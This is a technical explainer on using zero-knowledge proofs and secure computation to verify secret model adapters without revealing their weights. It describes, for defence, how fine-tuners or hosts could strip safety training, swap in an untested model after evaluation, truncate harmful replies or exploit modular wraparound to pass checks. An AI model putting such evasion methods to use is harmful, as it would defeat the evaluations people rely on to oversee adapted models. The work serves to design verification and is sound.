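# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation for verifying private model adapters

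## Private adapters and the cryptographic tools for checking them

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes the behaviour of a larger language model, the base model, without altering the base model's own weights. Companies and private users train adapters to fit a general model to their own work. Some keep their adapters secret because they trained them on personal or proprietary data, or because competitors would like to have them. This secrecy is a problem for anyone who has to vouch for the adapted model, since examining a set of weights ordinarily means loading it and running tests. Cryptography offers two families of tools for this problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets the holder of a secret convince someone else that a statement about the secret is true without revealing anything more. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together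 while each keeps its input private. Both ideas date from the 1980s, but their use on language models is recent, and work on adapters is newer still.

Phone platforms already load adapters from vendors and app developers (*Heirloom*, 2026), and newer methods train a personal adapter on the phone itself, using data such as the tags its owner puts on films or the messages they treat as urgent. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that personal adapters trained on an iPhone 17 Pro for a 3-billion-parameter model matched adapters from a server, and that training on a history of 405 records used about half a battery charge. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that skips training on the phone by using a second network to read the user's text and produce the adapter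 directly.

Either way, the adapter is created on the device, and the developer of the base model never receives it. Suppose the base model refused to help build a weapon, but the adapted model helps. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) lists the removal of safety training among the attacks available to anyone who controls the fine-tuning. The developer would like to know whether this has happened, but can't inspect the adapter or the private data used to train it. Customers of a company that sells access to a secretly adapted model are in much the same position, except that they can see the model's replies.

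### Low-rank adapters

The usual form of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter's rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the model computes Wx + BAx, in practice with a constant scaling factor on the second term. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

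A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 numbers in B and the same number in A, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 as many as the original matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one adapted version from 350 GB to about 35 MB by using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in each layer.

An adapter with only 131,072 parameters can change all 16.8 million weights in W, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and usually nearly all of its entries are nonzero. The change still has low rank, since every column of BA is a combination of the same 16 columns of B. The holder can also add BA into W before deployment, which Hu and colleagues recommend to avoid any loss of speed. The merged file then contains one ordinary matrix and no visible adapter, so establishing that it differs from the base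 model by a low-rank change requires reasoning about the drift, W′ − W, which is the difference between the adapted weights and the base weights.

Any such reasoning also depends on the exact version of the base model, because a fact about an adapter is a fact about the adapter and its base together. Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, according to *Heirloom*, and Apple's documentation ties each adapter to one version.

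### Commitments and a random challenge

Before proving anything about hidden weights, the holder has to fix them. Otherwise the holder could prove a fact about one set of weights and use another. The holder fixes the weights by publishing a commitment, which is a short value computed from the weights and a random string. A good commitment scheme is *binding*, meaning that the holder cannot later find different weights that fit the same value, and *hiding*, meaning that the value gives others no information about the weights.

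A simple commitment can be built from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The holder hashes the weights together with the random string and publishes the resulting fingerprint, which is perhaps 32 bytes long. The random string prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights against the fingerprint, so it is unnecessary for a base model with public weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open-weight models, commits to the weights with a plain hash tree, whose root anyone can recompute from the public file.

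A commitment proves nothing about its contents until the verifier, the party who checks, can ask the prover, the party who holds the secret, a question the prover could not predict. Here is a toy version of a check that Shang and colleagues use for updates that change only a few weights. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around after 100.

The base model has four weights, W = (3, 7, 2, 5). A fine-tuner claims to have changed only the second weight, by adding 4, so the claimed drift is D = (0, 4, 0, 0). In truth the fine-tuner has also raised the fourth weight by 1, and the adapted weights are W′ = (3, 11, 2, 6). The fine-tuner commits to W′ and to D. Only then does the verifier draw four random numbers, say v = (10, 20, 30, 40), multiply each into the matching position and add up:

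- v·W′ = 30 + 220 + 60 + 240 = 550, which is 45 modulo 101
- v·W = 30 + 140 + 60 + 200 = 430, which is 26 modulo 101
- v·D = 80

If the claim were true, 45 − 26 would equal 80. It equals 19, and the verifier rejects.

The check would have missed the hidden change only if the random number for the fourth position had been zero, which has a 1 in 101 chance. With q possible numbers, a random check misses any discrepancy with probability 1/q, however the fine-tuner spreads it across the weights. Three independent checks modulo 101 reduce the chance of a miss to about one in a million. Real systems often work modulo a prime of about 256 bits, which makes the chance negligible with a single check.

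The check works only if the fine-tuner commits before learning v. A fine-tuner who knew v before committing could also have moved the third weight by 66. The undeclared changes would then contribute 30 × 66 + 40 × 1 = 2,020, which is 20 × 101 and therefore zero modulo 101, so the false claim would pass.

### What makes a proof zero-knowledge

As described, the toy check leaks information about the hidden weights. The number 45 gives the verifier one linear equation in the four weights, so after four suitable questions the verifier could solve for all of them. The same thing happens at full scale. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

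To fix this, the prover commits to the sums as well, instead of sending the 45, and attaches a further proof that the committed numbers satisfy the equation. The verifier can then check that the equation holds without seeing its secret terms.

A zero-knowledge proof has a public statement, such as "the weights behind this commitment satisfy that limit", and a secret *witness* that makes the statement true, in this case the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs have three defining properties.

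- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no cheating prover can get it accepted, except with negligible probability. For a model, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) spells out, this means that a trainer cannot swap in other weights than the committed ones, alter the declared architecture, or claim a value that the committed weights do not attain.
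- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the witness.

To establish the last property, which covers everything a verifier might ever work out, cryptographers write a *simulator*. This program receives only the public statement and produces transcripts that no feasible test can distinguish from real ones. The simulator never had the weights, so its transcripts can't reveal anything about them, and therefore neither can the real ones. It uses the same trick as the fine-tuner who moved the third weight by 66, choosing the challenge first and then making commitments to fit it. A real prover has to commit before seeing the challenge, so the simulator's existence doesn't undermine soundness.

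A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness but leaves the statement public. If the statement is that a model scored 91% on some test, everyone learns the score. The architecture tends to be public too. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) say in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that their proofs implicitly reveal the general kind of network used. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve, a proof system Anthropic released in November 2026, also hides the weights but not the architecture. For an adapter, the public statement would include a limit on the rank.

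Many of the systems for language models produce a zkSNARK, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. *Succinct* means that the proof is short and takes little computation to check compared with the computation it verifies. *Non-interactive* means that the prover sends one message and the verifier need not be present. The random challenge comes from a hash of the prover's commitments, and the prover cannot usefully steer that hash. An auditor or anyone else with a copy of the proof can therefore check it years later. *Argument* means that soundness holds against provers with feasible computing power but might fail against one with unlimited power.

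Some zkSNARKs also need a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates public parameters once and must destroy the random numbers used to make them to keep the system secure. South and colleagues use parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share. Other constructions need no trusted setup, but Shang and colleagues note that their proofs are larger.

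### Computing on secrets from two sides

All of this assumes that one party holds all the secret data. That isn't true when a safety evaluator's test prompts are also confidential, perhaps because the adapter's owner would otherwise train on them. The evaluator has the prompts and the owner has the weights, so neither can run the test alone, but MPC lets them run it together without revealing their inputs to each other.

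A common technique is to split every secret number into random-looking shares. Working modulo 101 again, the owner might split the weight 45 into 17 and 28, keep the 17 and send the 28 to the evaluator. Since the owner picked 17 at random, the evaluator learns nothing about the weight from 28. The evaluator likewise splits the numbers that encode the prompts. To add two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds, and the two results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder because the parties have to exchange masked messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. At the end, the parties combine only the shares of the final result, such as the number of harmful requests the model answered.

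The protocol's guarantees depend on how the parties may misbehave. A *semi-honest* party follows the instructions but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may deviate from the instructions in any way, for instance by sending wrong shares to change the result. Protecting against malicious parties is possible but requires more computation and communication.

Even with those protections, the owner could still submit a harmless adapter in place of the real one, because MPC computes correctly on whatever inputs the parties provide. To prevent this, the protocol has to tie the owner's input to a published commitment. South and colleagues also point out that multiparty computation of a model's outputs keeps the inputs private but gives the public no proof that the computation was correct.

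### Four statements about hidden weights

The table lists four quite different things one may want to establish about an adapter. W denotes the base weights and W′ the adapted weights. In each case the verifier holds a commitment to W′.

| Kind of proof | Exact statement | Who proves | Who checks | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness proof | The drift W′ − W satisfies a stated limit on its norm, its rank or the number of changed weights | The party that trained the adapter | The base model's developer, an auditor or a platform operator | W′ and the drift |
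| Evaluation proof | The model with weights W′ reaches a stated score on a set of test prompts | The holder of the adapter | A customer, auditor or regulator | W′ and, with an extra step, the individual answers |
| Training proof | A stated procedure, run from W on committed data, produces W′ | The trainer | An auditor | W′, the data and every intermediate state |
| Inference proof | The model with weights W′ gives reply y to prompt x | The party that runs the model | Whoever receives the reply | W′ |

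In principle, a closeness proof suits the phone well. The developer sets a limit once, and software on each phone computes a proof for its own adapter, which never leaves the device. The prover needs both W and W′, so the method suits base models whose weights the fine-tuner has. A customer who adapts a closed model through its developer's servers could not produce the proof alone. Shang and colleagues state that the limit constrains how the weights change but does not guarantee benign behaviour, and they want behavioural testing as well.

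Evaluation proofs address behaviour directly. South and colleagues build one from many inference proofs, one for each test item or, for generated text, one for each token. Each inference proof carries the same hash of the weights. Simply bundling the proofs lets the verifier compute the score but exposes every answer. A further proof over the whole bundle can hide the answers and release only the score. The verifier then knows that weights with this score exist and that the prover has them, but not whether anybody uses them.

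For training, the natural statement to prove is the one in the table, which is demanding because it covers every step from the base weights to the finished adapter. *zkLLMPoT* proves a narrower statement, that the committed weights attain a claimed value of the training objective on a public set of texts, compared with an earlier checkpoint if needed. This is closer to an evaluation than to a record of how the weights were produced. "Proof of training" can refer to either statement, so readers should check which one is meant.

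Much of the engineering has gone into inference proofs. Solberg writes the statement to be proved as y = F(W, x, r), where r is a random seed that the server did not choose and F is an *integer model*, a version of the language model in whole-number arithmetic. Without such a proof, a client cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the server compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. Qu, Sun and colleagues observe in *zkGPT* that a server may swap in a smaller model because it costs less to run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a similar problem for outside evaluators, who cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one now serving customers.

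South and colleagues compare this last danger to the Volkswagen emissions affair. A vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, which lowers its performance, and reports the safety results, but then serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. The evaluation proof is still valid, so a customer can detect the fraud only by also demanding an inference proof and comparing the two commitments. The commitments have to match for every combination in the table, because a closeness proof for one commitment and a good score for another don't show that any single model has both properties.

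Generating a proof is much slower than running the model, so South and colleagues let the provider answer at once and prove later, when a customer challenges a reply. The late proof establishes that the provider has a model with the right commitment that can produce this reply, but not that this model produced it at the time. They consider the difference small if customers challenge enough varied replies.

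### Who may cheat, and who may see what

Shang and colleagues set out a three-party threat model that fits adapters well. The base model's provider is honest and publishes a correct commitment to W. The fine-tuner has full access to W and may do anything, including poisoning the training data, editing weights by hand, or searching for a proof that passes after seeing the final weights. The verifier chooses the limit, receives the commitments and the proof, and must learn nothing else. For evaluation and inference proofs, the suspect is the model's host, which may claim a score that none of its models attains, or serve a different model from the one it tested. Joint computation must allow for either party being dishonest, because the evaluator might try to obtain the weights and the adapter's owner might try to obtain the prompts.

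On a phone, the owner fills several of these roles, holding the adapter, running the model and reading the replies, so an inference proof addressed to the owner is pointless. The people with something at stake are the developer and anyone the replies might harm. Cryptography also cannot force the owner to produce a proof, so someone has to make something the owner wants depend on it. For example, a platform could load only adapters with a valid closeness proof, but it would then have to trust the software on a device it does not control.

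Hardware attestation is another way to address that worry. A chip signs a report of the code and weights it has loaded, using a key that its maker built in. The verifier must then trust the chip maker, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of such chips. A cryptographic proof relies instead on mathematical assumptions and on the correctness of the program that checks it.

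## How a model's computation is turned into a proof

An evaluation proof contains many inference proofs, so the method for proving inference matters for evaluations as well as for checking whether a server is running a cheaper model than promised.

The steps go roughly in this order. The developer writes a version of the model in whole-number arithmetic and commits to its weights. The prover runs this version, records the intermediate values (the inputs and outputs of each operation in every layer) and commits to those the proof needs. It then proves that the values are consistent with each other, using a protocol called sumcheck for matrix products and lookup tables for most other operations. Finally, the prover replaces the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, so the proof is a file instead of an exchange of messages.

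### Why the model has to use whole numbers

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

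A graphics processor adds thousands of terms for each output, in an order that depends on the program it runs and how many other requests it is handling. The same weights and prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers on two runs. Solberg concludes that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs in the sense a proof requires. Even a slight difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that can change every later token.

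An integer model removes the ambiguity because sums of whole numbers are exact in any order. In Sable, Solberg's proof system, the weights and nearly all the inputs to matrix products are whole numbers from −127 to 127, scaled by shared powers of two. Sable rounds only at stated points and by a stated rule. The random choice of the next token is also reproducible, because the sampling seed depends on a number that the client picks.

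The integer model still differs from the floating-point model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. If a provider serves the floating-point model, the proof covers a model that customers never use. The provider can avoid this by serving the integer model, and Solberg wrote an engine that does so. An adapter's owner has the same choice. If the safety test uses the integer version and the phone runs the floating-point version, the proof is evidence about the phone only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

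*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, tries to avoid using an integer model. The server runs ordinary inference and commits to the recorded inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The proof covers a random sample of blocks and shows that each block's recorded output is within the possible rounding error of the correct result for its recorded inputs. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, errors do not build up from layer to layer.

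The resulting statement is weaker. With the default settings, a server can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch crude cheats, such as switching to a smaller model, which makes every block wrong. Leaving out an adapter could be harder to catch. If the adapter is attached to only a few matrices, only the blocks for those matrices are inconsistent with their inputs. Their share of the computation may fall below the threshold, although Song's rules also count some connected blocks toward that share.

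### Keeping numbers from wrapping around

A cheating prover can exploit the fact that a proof does its arithmetic modulo a prime, while a model does not. Suppose the model divides 7 by 4 and rounds down, and the proof works modulo 101. The natural check is that the quotient c and a remainder r between 0 and 3 satisfy 4c + r = 7. The correct answer is c = 1 and r = 3, but c = 27 and r = 0 also pass, because 4 × 27 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The prover could therefore replace 1 with 27 and change everything the model computes afterwards.

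Also checking that c is at most 24 prevents this, because 4c plus the remainder is then at most 99. The total cannot wrap around, so only the true quotient fits.

The risk of wraparound depends on the size of the prime. With a prime of about 255 bits, any value that occurs in a language model fits in a single number. Sable uses 2,130,706,433, a 31-bit prime, because numbers of that size fit the processor's native arithmetic and make the prover fast. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about a quarter of that prime. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every equation and proves that no equation can wrap if its values obey them. A missing bound can be hard to spot. For instance, 130,050 × 2¹⁴ exceeds the prime by 32,767, so without one range check a prover could scale a whole row of values wrongly and still satisfy the equations.

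### Proving a matrix product by sumcheck

Matrix products make up most of a model's arithmetic. Sumcheck lets a verifier check a product without recomputing it, by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single random point. For example, a layer with four inputs and two outputs, again modulo 101, might have a matrix W with rows (3, 7, 2, 5) and (1, 4, 6, 2), and receive the input x = (2, 1, 3, 4). The prover has committed to W and x and claims, correctly, that Wx = (39, 32).

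*Blending the outputs.* The verifier draws a random number, say 10, and combines the two outputs as (1 − 10) × 39 + 10 × 32 = −31, which is 70 modulo 101. Combining the two rows of W in the same way gives the row (84, 78, 42, 76). The two claims are now replaced by the single claim that this row times x equals 70.

*Round one.* The prover splits the row and x into halves and blends the halves with an unknown a:

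- row: (1 − a) × (84, 78) + a × (42, 76)
- input: (1 − a) × (2, 1) + a × (3, 4)

Multiplying the blended row by the blended input gives a quadratic in a, which the prover sends:

g(a) = 44 + 30a + 53a²

At a = 0 the blend is the first half, and at a = 1 it is the second half, so g(0) + g(1) has to equal the whole sum. The verifier computes 44 + 26 = 70 and continues. It draws a = 3 and gets g(3) = 5. The claim is now that two vectors of length two, the row (59, 72) and the input (5, 10), have a dot product of 5.

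In round two, the prover blends the two remaining entries in the same way and sends h(b) = 93 + 57b + 65b². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 93 + 13 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101. It then draws b = 4 and gets h(4) = 48.

At the final check, one blended number remains from each input, 10 from W and 25 from x. The verifier has seen neither W nor x, but the commitment scheme lets the prover reveal these blended numbers and prove that they match the committed data. Their product is 10 × 25 = 250, which is 48 modulo 101, and the verifier accepts.

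Now suppose the prover claims the output (39, 33). The blended claim becomes 80. The honest quadratic adds up to 70, so the verifier would reject it at once. The prover instead sends 49 + 30a + 53a², which does add up to 80. At a = 3 this gives 10, but the true value is 5, so the prover has to cheat again in round two. It sends 45 + 57b + 65b², which adds up to 10. At b = 4 this gives 0, but the committed data give 10 × 25, or 48, so the verifier rejects the claim.

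A cheating prover goes undetected only if a random draw lands on a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance of this in each round is at most 2 in 101. The initial blending adds 1 in 101, for a total of at most 5 in 101. Sable draws its random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ values, which makes the chance negligible.

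For 4,096 inputs, the verifier needs 12 rounds because each round halves the vectors. Proving a large matrix product takes the prover much less work than computing it. Multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by the values of 4,096 tokens takes 68.7 billion multiplications. Solberg uses Thaler's result that the prover's extra work grows with the total size of the two matrices, about 34 million numbers, instead of with the number of multiplications.

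In a real model, x is usually the result of an earlier step, so the final claim about x becomes the next thing to prove. Sable goes forwards through the model to compute and commit, then proves the layers in reverse order, from the reply back to the prompt. It recomputes each layer's values when it reaches that layer, so it never has to hold the details of more than one layer at a time.

### Lookup tables for the rest

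Some steps require more than additions and multiplications. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to one, needs exponentials. Normalization, which rescales each token's values, needs a square root. Activation functions such as SiLU transform values nonlinearly between matrix products. Each step of an integer model has finitely many possible inputs, so the designer can list every input with its correct output in a public table. The prover then has to show that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

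LogUp, one widely used lookup argument, does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 3 and 2. The prover commits to these three values and to a count for each table entry, in this case 0, 2 and 1. Only then does the verifier draw a random Z and check that

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 2) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)

If one of the looked-up values had been 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal, except by chance at a few values of Z. For a table of input-output pairs, the protocol uses another random number, β, to merge each pair into one value, input + β × output. Further sumchecks let the verifier avoid adding up the fractions itself.

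Wrapping around can hide a forbidden value here too. If a prover uses the forbidden value 5 exactly 101 times, this adds 101/(Z − 5) to the left side, which is zero modulo 101. This is a practical problem in large models. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times Sable's prime, and therefore splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, or about a billion, each with its own counts.

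In Sable's softmax, the prover names the largest attention score in a row, subtracts every score from it and looks up each difference in a table of exponentials. The table has no entries for negative differences, so no score can be larger than the named one, and another lookup shows that the named score is in the row. The prover then uses a table of reciprocals for the division. Rounding also uses lookups, because it needs range checks like "c is at most 24", which are lookups in a table of allowed values. The prover has to round each output of almost every matrix product, and Solberg finds that commitments, lookups and equation checks of this kind take up nearly all of the prover's time.

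Tables can also introduce approximation error, depending on how finely they divide the range of inputs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries for softmax, normalization and activations, with almost no measured loss in the quality of the model's predictions. In Sable, the tables are part of the model's definition, so changing a table changes the model. The verifier must therefore get a fingerprint of the tables from a source other than the server.

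### Checking a finished reply in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, but a single proof can cover a whole reply because the reply already exists when the prover starts. The prover can join the prompt and the reply into one text, run the model over all positions at once, and show that each token of the reply is the one the model would have chosen. This works because the computation at any position uses only the token there and those before it. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 20, the proof covers 119 positions, since the last token isn't used to predict another.

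If the model always picks the most likely token, the prover has to show that no other token in the vocabulary has a higher score than the chosen one. If the model samples at random, the prover has to show that the agreed seed leads to the chosen token.

The statement also needs a rule for where the reply ends. Without one, any opening part of a valid reply would also be valid, and the owner of an adapter under test could cut off a harmful reply after a harmless first sentence. Sable's proofs include this rule. Solberg writes that in FlashProve, a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts some that were not the most likely.

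### Removing the verifier's questions

In the sumcheck above, the verifier had to be present to draw 10, 3 and 4. Non-interactive proofs use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which takes these values from a hash instead. The 10 would come from a hash of the statement, the commitments and the claimed output, and the 3 from a hash of those same inputs and the first quadratic.

The prover must fix the data before it learns the random number used to test them, as in the toy check on the fine-tuner. Sable therefore commits to the whole model's recorded values and all the lookup counts before it computes Z.

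Without a live verifier to notice repeated failures, a cheating prover can also retry as often as it likes. It can vary its commitments until the hash function produces random numbers that let a false proof pass, which would take about 20 tries at a 5 in 101 chance per attempt. Solberg bounds the overall risk by the chance of success per attempt multiplied by the number of hashes the cheat can compute. Real systems therefore need extremely small error rates. Sable's is 2⁻¹⁰³, which includes the effect of a computational puzzle that makes each attempt require more computation.

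### The adapted layer

A layer with an adapter computes y = Wx + BAx. If it computes Ax first and then multiplies the result by B, each weight is used in one multiplication per token. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 1/128 as many weights as the matrix, so it increases the number of multiplications by 0.78%.

The same sumcheck method handles the extra term, BAx. The verifier's random blend turns the output y into a single number, which the prover splits into a part due to Wx and a part due to BAx. A 12-round sumcheck connects the first part to W and x. For the second part, let u = Ax, which has 16 entries. A 4-round sumcheck connects the second part to B and u, and a 12-round sumcheck then connects u to A and x. Finally, the prover opens W from the base model's commitment, and A and B from the adapter's. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover must keep both parts hidden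 behind commitments, because the size of the adapter's contribution would reveal something about its weights.

The adapter's intermediate values can be too large for the number format. With entries up to 127 in size, an entry of Ax can reach 4,096 × 127², or about 66 million. Multiplying by B and adding 16 such terms can give 134 billion, about 63 times Sable's prime. The integer model would therefore have to round the 16 entries of u to small numbers before multiplying by B, which adds little work. The result BAx generally has a different scale from Wx. If the designer can choose the scales so that the two sums add exactly, one rounding step is enough for both. Otherwise the prover has to round another 4,096 outputs per token, as many as the base layer has. Rounding takes a lot of computation to prove, so the adapter's share of the proving work could be well above 0.78%.

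The holder could avoid all this by merging the adapter into the base weights and proving an ordinary layer with W′ = W + BA. But then the prover needs a new hiding commitment to all 16.8 million numbers instead of 131,072. The merged weights must also be rounded to 8 bits. Where an entry of BA is small compared with the rounding step, the entry of W′ often rounds to the same whole number as the entry of W, and that part of the adapter disappears. The merged and unmerged versions are then different integer models, so a safety result for one does not automatically apply to the other.

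Proving only the adapter's 0.78% would leave the verifier to compute Wx, which requires x as well as the public W. In the first adapted layer, x depends only on the prompt and public weights, so a verifier who has the prompt can compute it. Later values depend on the hidden adapter and must stay secret. If the prover revealed y for the first adapted layer, the verifier could subtract Wx and learn BAx, and 4,096 linearly independent inputs would be enough to determine BA. The prover must therefore also prove the base model's computation in every layer after the first adapted one. Hu and colleagues put adapters in every layer of GPT-3, and with that placement the prover would have to prove practically the whole forward pass.

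Public base weights still help in two smaller ways. All adapters for the same base can share one commitment to W, which doesn't need to hide W. The verifier can also check directly that the entries of W are within the range that Solberg's soundness argument assumes. For hidden weights, Solberg suggests a one-time range proof, which for a rank-16 adapter would cover only A and B.

### The main designs

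EZKL and ZKML translate the model into a circuit, which is a long list of small equations, and pass it to Halo2, a proof system that can handle any computation in that form. This general approach is convenient, and South and colleagues used EZKL on models ranging from simple statistical ones to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. But a general circuit typically spells out the multiplications in a matrix product, so it loses the large reduction in work that sumcheck offers. When Wang tested EZKL, it ran out of 64 GB of memory before reaching the layer width of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

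zkLLM and zkGPT instead use sumcheck for the matrix products and add special methods for the remaining operations. zkLLM has its own lookup argument and a separate protocol for attention. In zkGPT, Qu and colleagues combine constraints to make the non-linear steps cheaper and rearrange the circuit so that more of the work can run in parallel. Both systems use the large primes that make wrapping around a minor concern. On the other hand, Solberg objects that both approximate the non-linear functions without defining exactly which integer model the server should run.

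NanoZK still uses Halo2 but divides the model into layers and proves each one separately. Each layer's proof refers to commitments to its input and output, and a chain of hashes links each output to the next layer's input. Different machines can then prove different layers at the same time, and no machine needs memory for the whole model. Wang measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128 and projected the times for larger ones.

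An auditor could save time by checking only some layers, and Wang offers a method for choosing the most sensitive ones. Wang acknowledges that this loses the full guarantee. It is particularly risky for adapters, because a dishonest owner who can guess which layers the auditor will skip could use different adapter weights there.

Recursion is another way to manage a large computation. It replaces many proofs with a single proof that a verifier would have accepted them all. Yunxiao Wang (2025) uses recursion in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* to prove inference without a trusted setup. Solberg plans to add recursion to Sable.

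Sable and FlashProve use small primes, of 31 and 64 bits, and hash functions. To commit to a column of numbers, the prover lengthens it with an error-correcting code, so that any two different columns will differ in many places once encoded, and puts the result in a hash tree. The verifier then checks a modest number of random places. This method needs no trusted setup and suits graphics processors. Both systems also load the model in pieces. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve passes the weights through the processor in layer-sized segments, so one 80 GB card can produce proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters.

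Neither system is ready for a secret adapter on an ordinary phone model. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Infobae it only works with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. Sable handles dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but each proof reveals the encoded weights at 153 random places. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a model with columns of 8 million weights. A rank-16 matrix A has only 65,536 entries, so by the same formula about 150 proofs would expose it if it fills its own column. Sable would therefore need its planned zero-knowledge layers before an owner could safely use it for an adapter.

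## Proving that an adapter stays close to the base model

A closeness proof concerns only the weights, so the prover never has to run the model. Shang and colleagues call the property it proves *fine-tuning integrity*. The verifier first chooses a drift class, a set of permitted changes to the base weights. The proof that the actual change belongs to this class must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

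Shang and colleagues construct proofs for three classes, which limit the drift's norm, its rank or the number of changed weights. The norm measures the overall size of the drift. For a matrix, it is usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Limiting the norm does not limit the rank, or vice versa. Multiplying a rank-1 drift by a million leaves its rank at 1, and a drift too small to affect any output can have full rank.

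### Checking the norm with random projections

Computing a norm directly means squaring every entry of the drift inside the proof. Shang and colleagues avoid this with random projections. The verifier draws a random number for each weight from a distribution with mean zero and variance one. The prover multiplies each entry of the drift by its number and adds up the results, and the sum is the projection. For example, the drift (3, 4) has norm 5. If the random numbers are plus or minus 1, the possible projections are 7, 1, −1 and −7, and their squares average 25, the square of the norm. In general, the standard deviation of a projection equals the norm of the drift, so a large drift tends to produce large projections.

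The prover commits to several projections, then proves that each follows from the committed weights and that none exceeds a threshold. The size of the proof depends on the number of projections, not the number of weights.

For a norm limit of 1 and an error rate of one in a million, the paper's parameters give 56 projections and a threshold of about 6.09. The threshold is that high because all 56 projections must stay below it when the drift has norm 1, which is within the limit. This also leaves a lot of room for a drift over the limit to pass. The figures in the next table are calculated from these parameters, not taken from the paper. They assume that each projection is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for a sum over many weights.

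| Norm of the drift, where the limit is 1 | Chance of passing all 56 checks |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99.9998% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.00007% |

If the drift has a norm of 2, for example, the threshold is about three standard deviations away. A single projection exceeds it 0.23% of the time, so all 56 stay below it 88% of the time. This error rate falls to one in a million only when the drift is about five times the limit.

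The theorem makes a much stronger claim, that any accepted drift has a norm below (1 + γ) times the limit, where γ is a fixed constant. The proof sketch assumes that a drift above that level pushes each projection over the threshold with some constant probability. But the threshold comes from an upper bound on the probability of a large projection, which can't show that an oversized drift makes large projections likely. Nor is this probability constant, because a smaller target error rate raises the threshold and makes each projection less likely to exceed it. Shang and colleagues also report that their check rejects any drift more than ten percent over the limit with near certainty. By the calculation above, it would reject a drift exactly ten percent over the limit only about twice in a million attempts.

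Adding the squares of the projections and comparing the total with a limit would work better. By the same kind of calculation, 56 projections would then separate a norm of 1 from a norm of about 2.5, with an error rate of one in a million in each direction. Separating 1 from 1.1 would take about 5,000 projections.

Shang and colleagues use the Fiat-Shamir transform, so a cheating prover could also retry in private. A drift of norm 4 would pass after about 2,100 attempts on average, and even an error rate of one in a million would be far too high.

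### Exact norm proofs from federated learning

Researchers had already built exact norm proofs for federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data, and a server adds the updates together. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, which protects each device's data but also hides malicious updates. The server therefore needs a way to check properties of updates it can't see, much as a developer does with a secret adapter.

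In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each client commits separately to every number in its update and to the square of every number, and proves that the squares are correct. Anyone can combine these commitments into a commitment to the sum of the committed numbers. The server combines the commitments to the squares, and the client proves that their total is below the limit.

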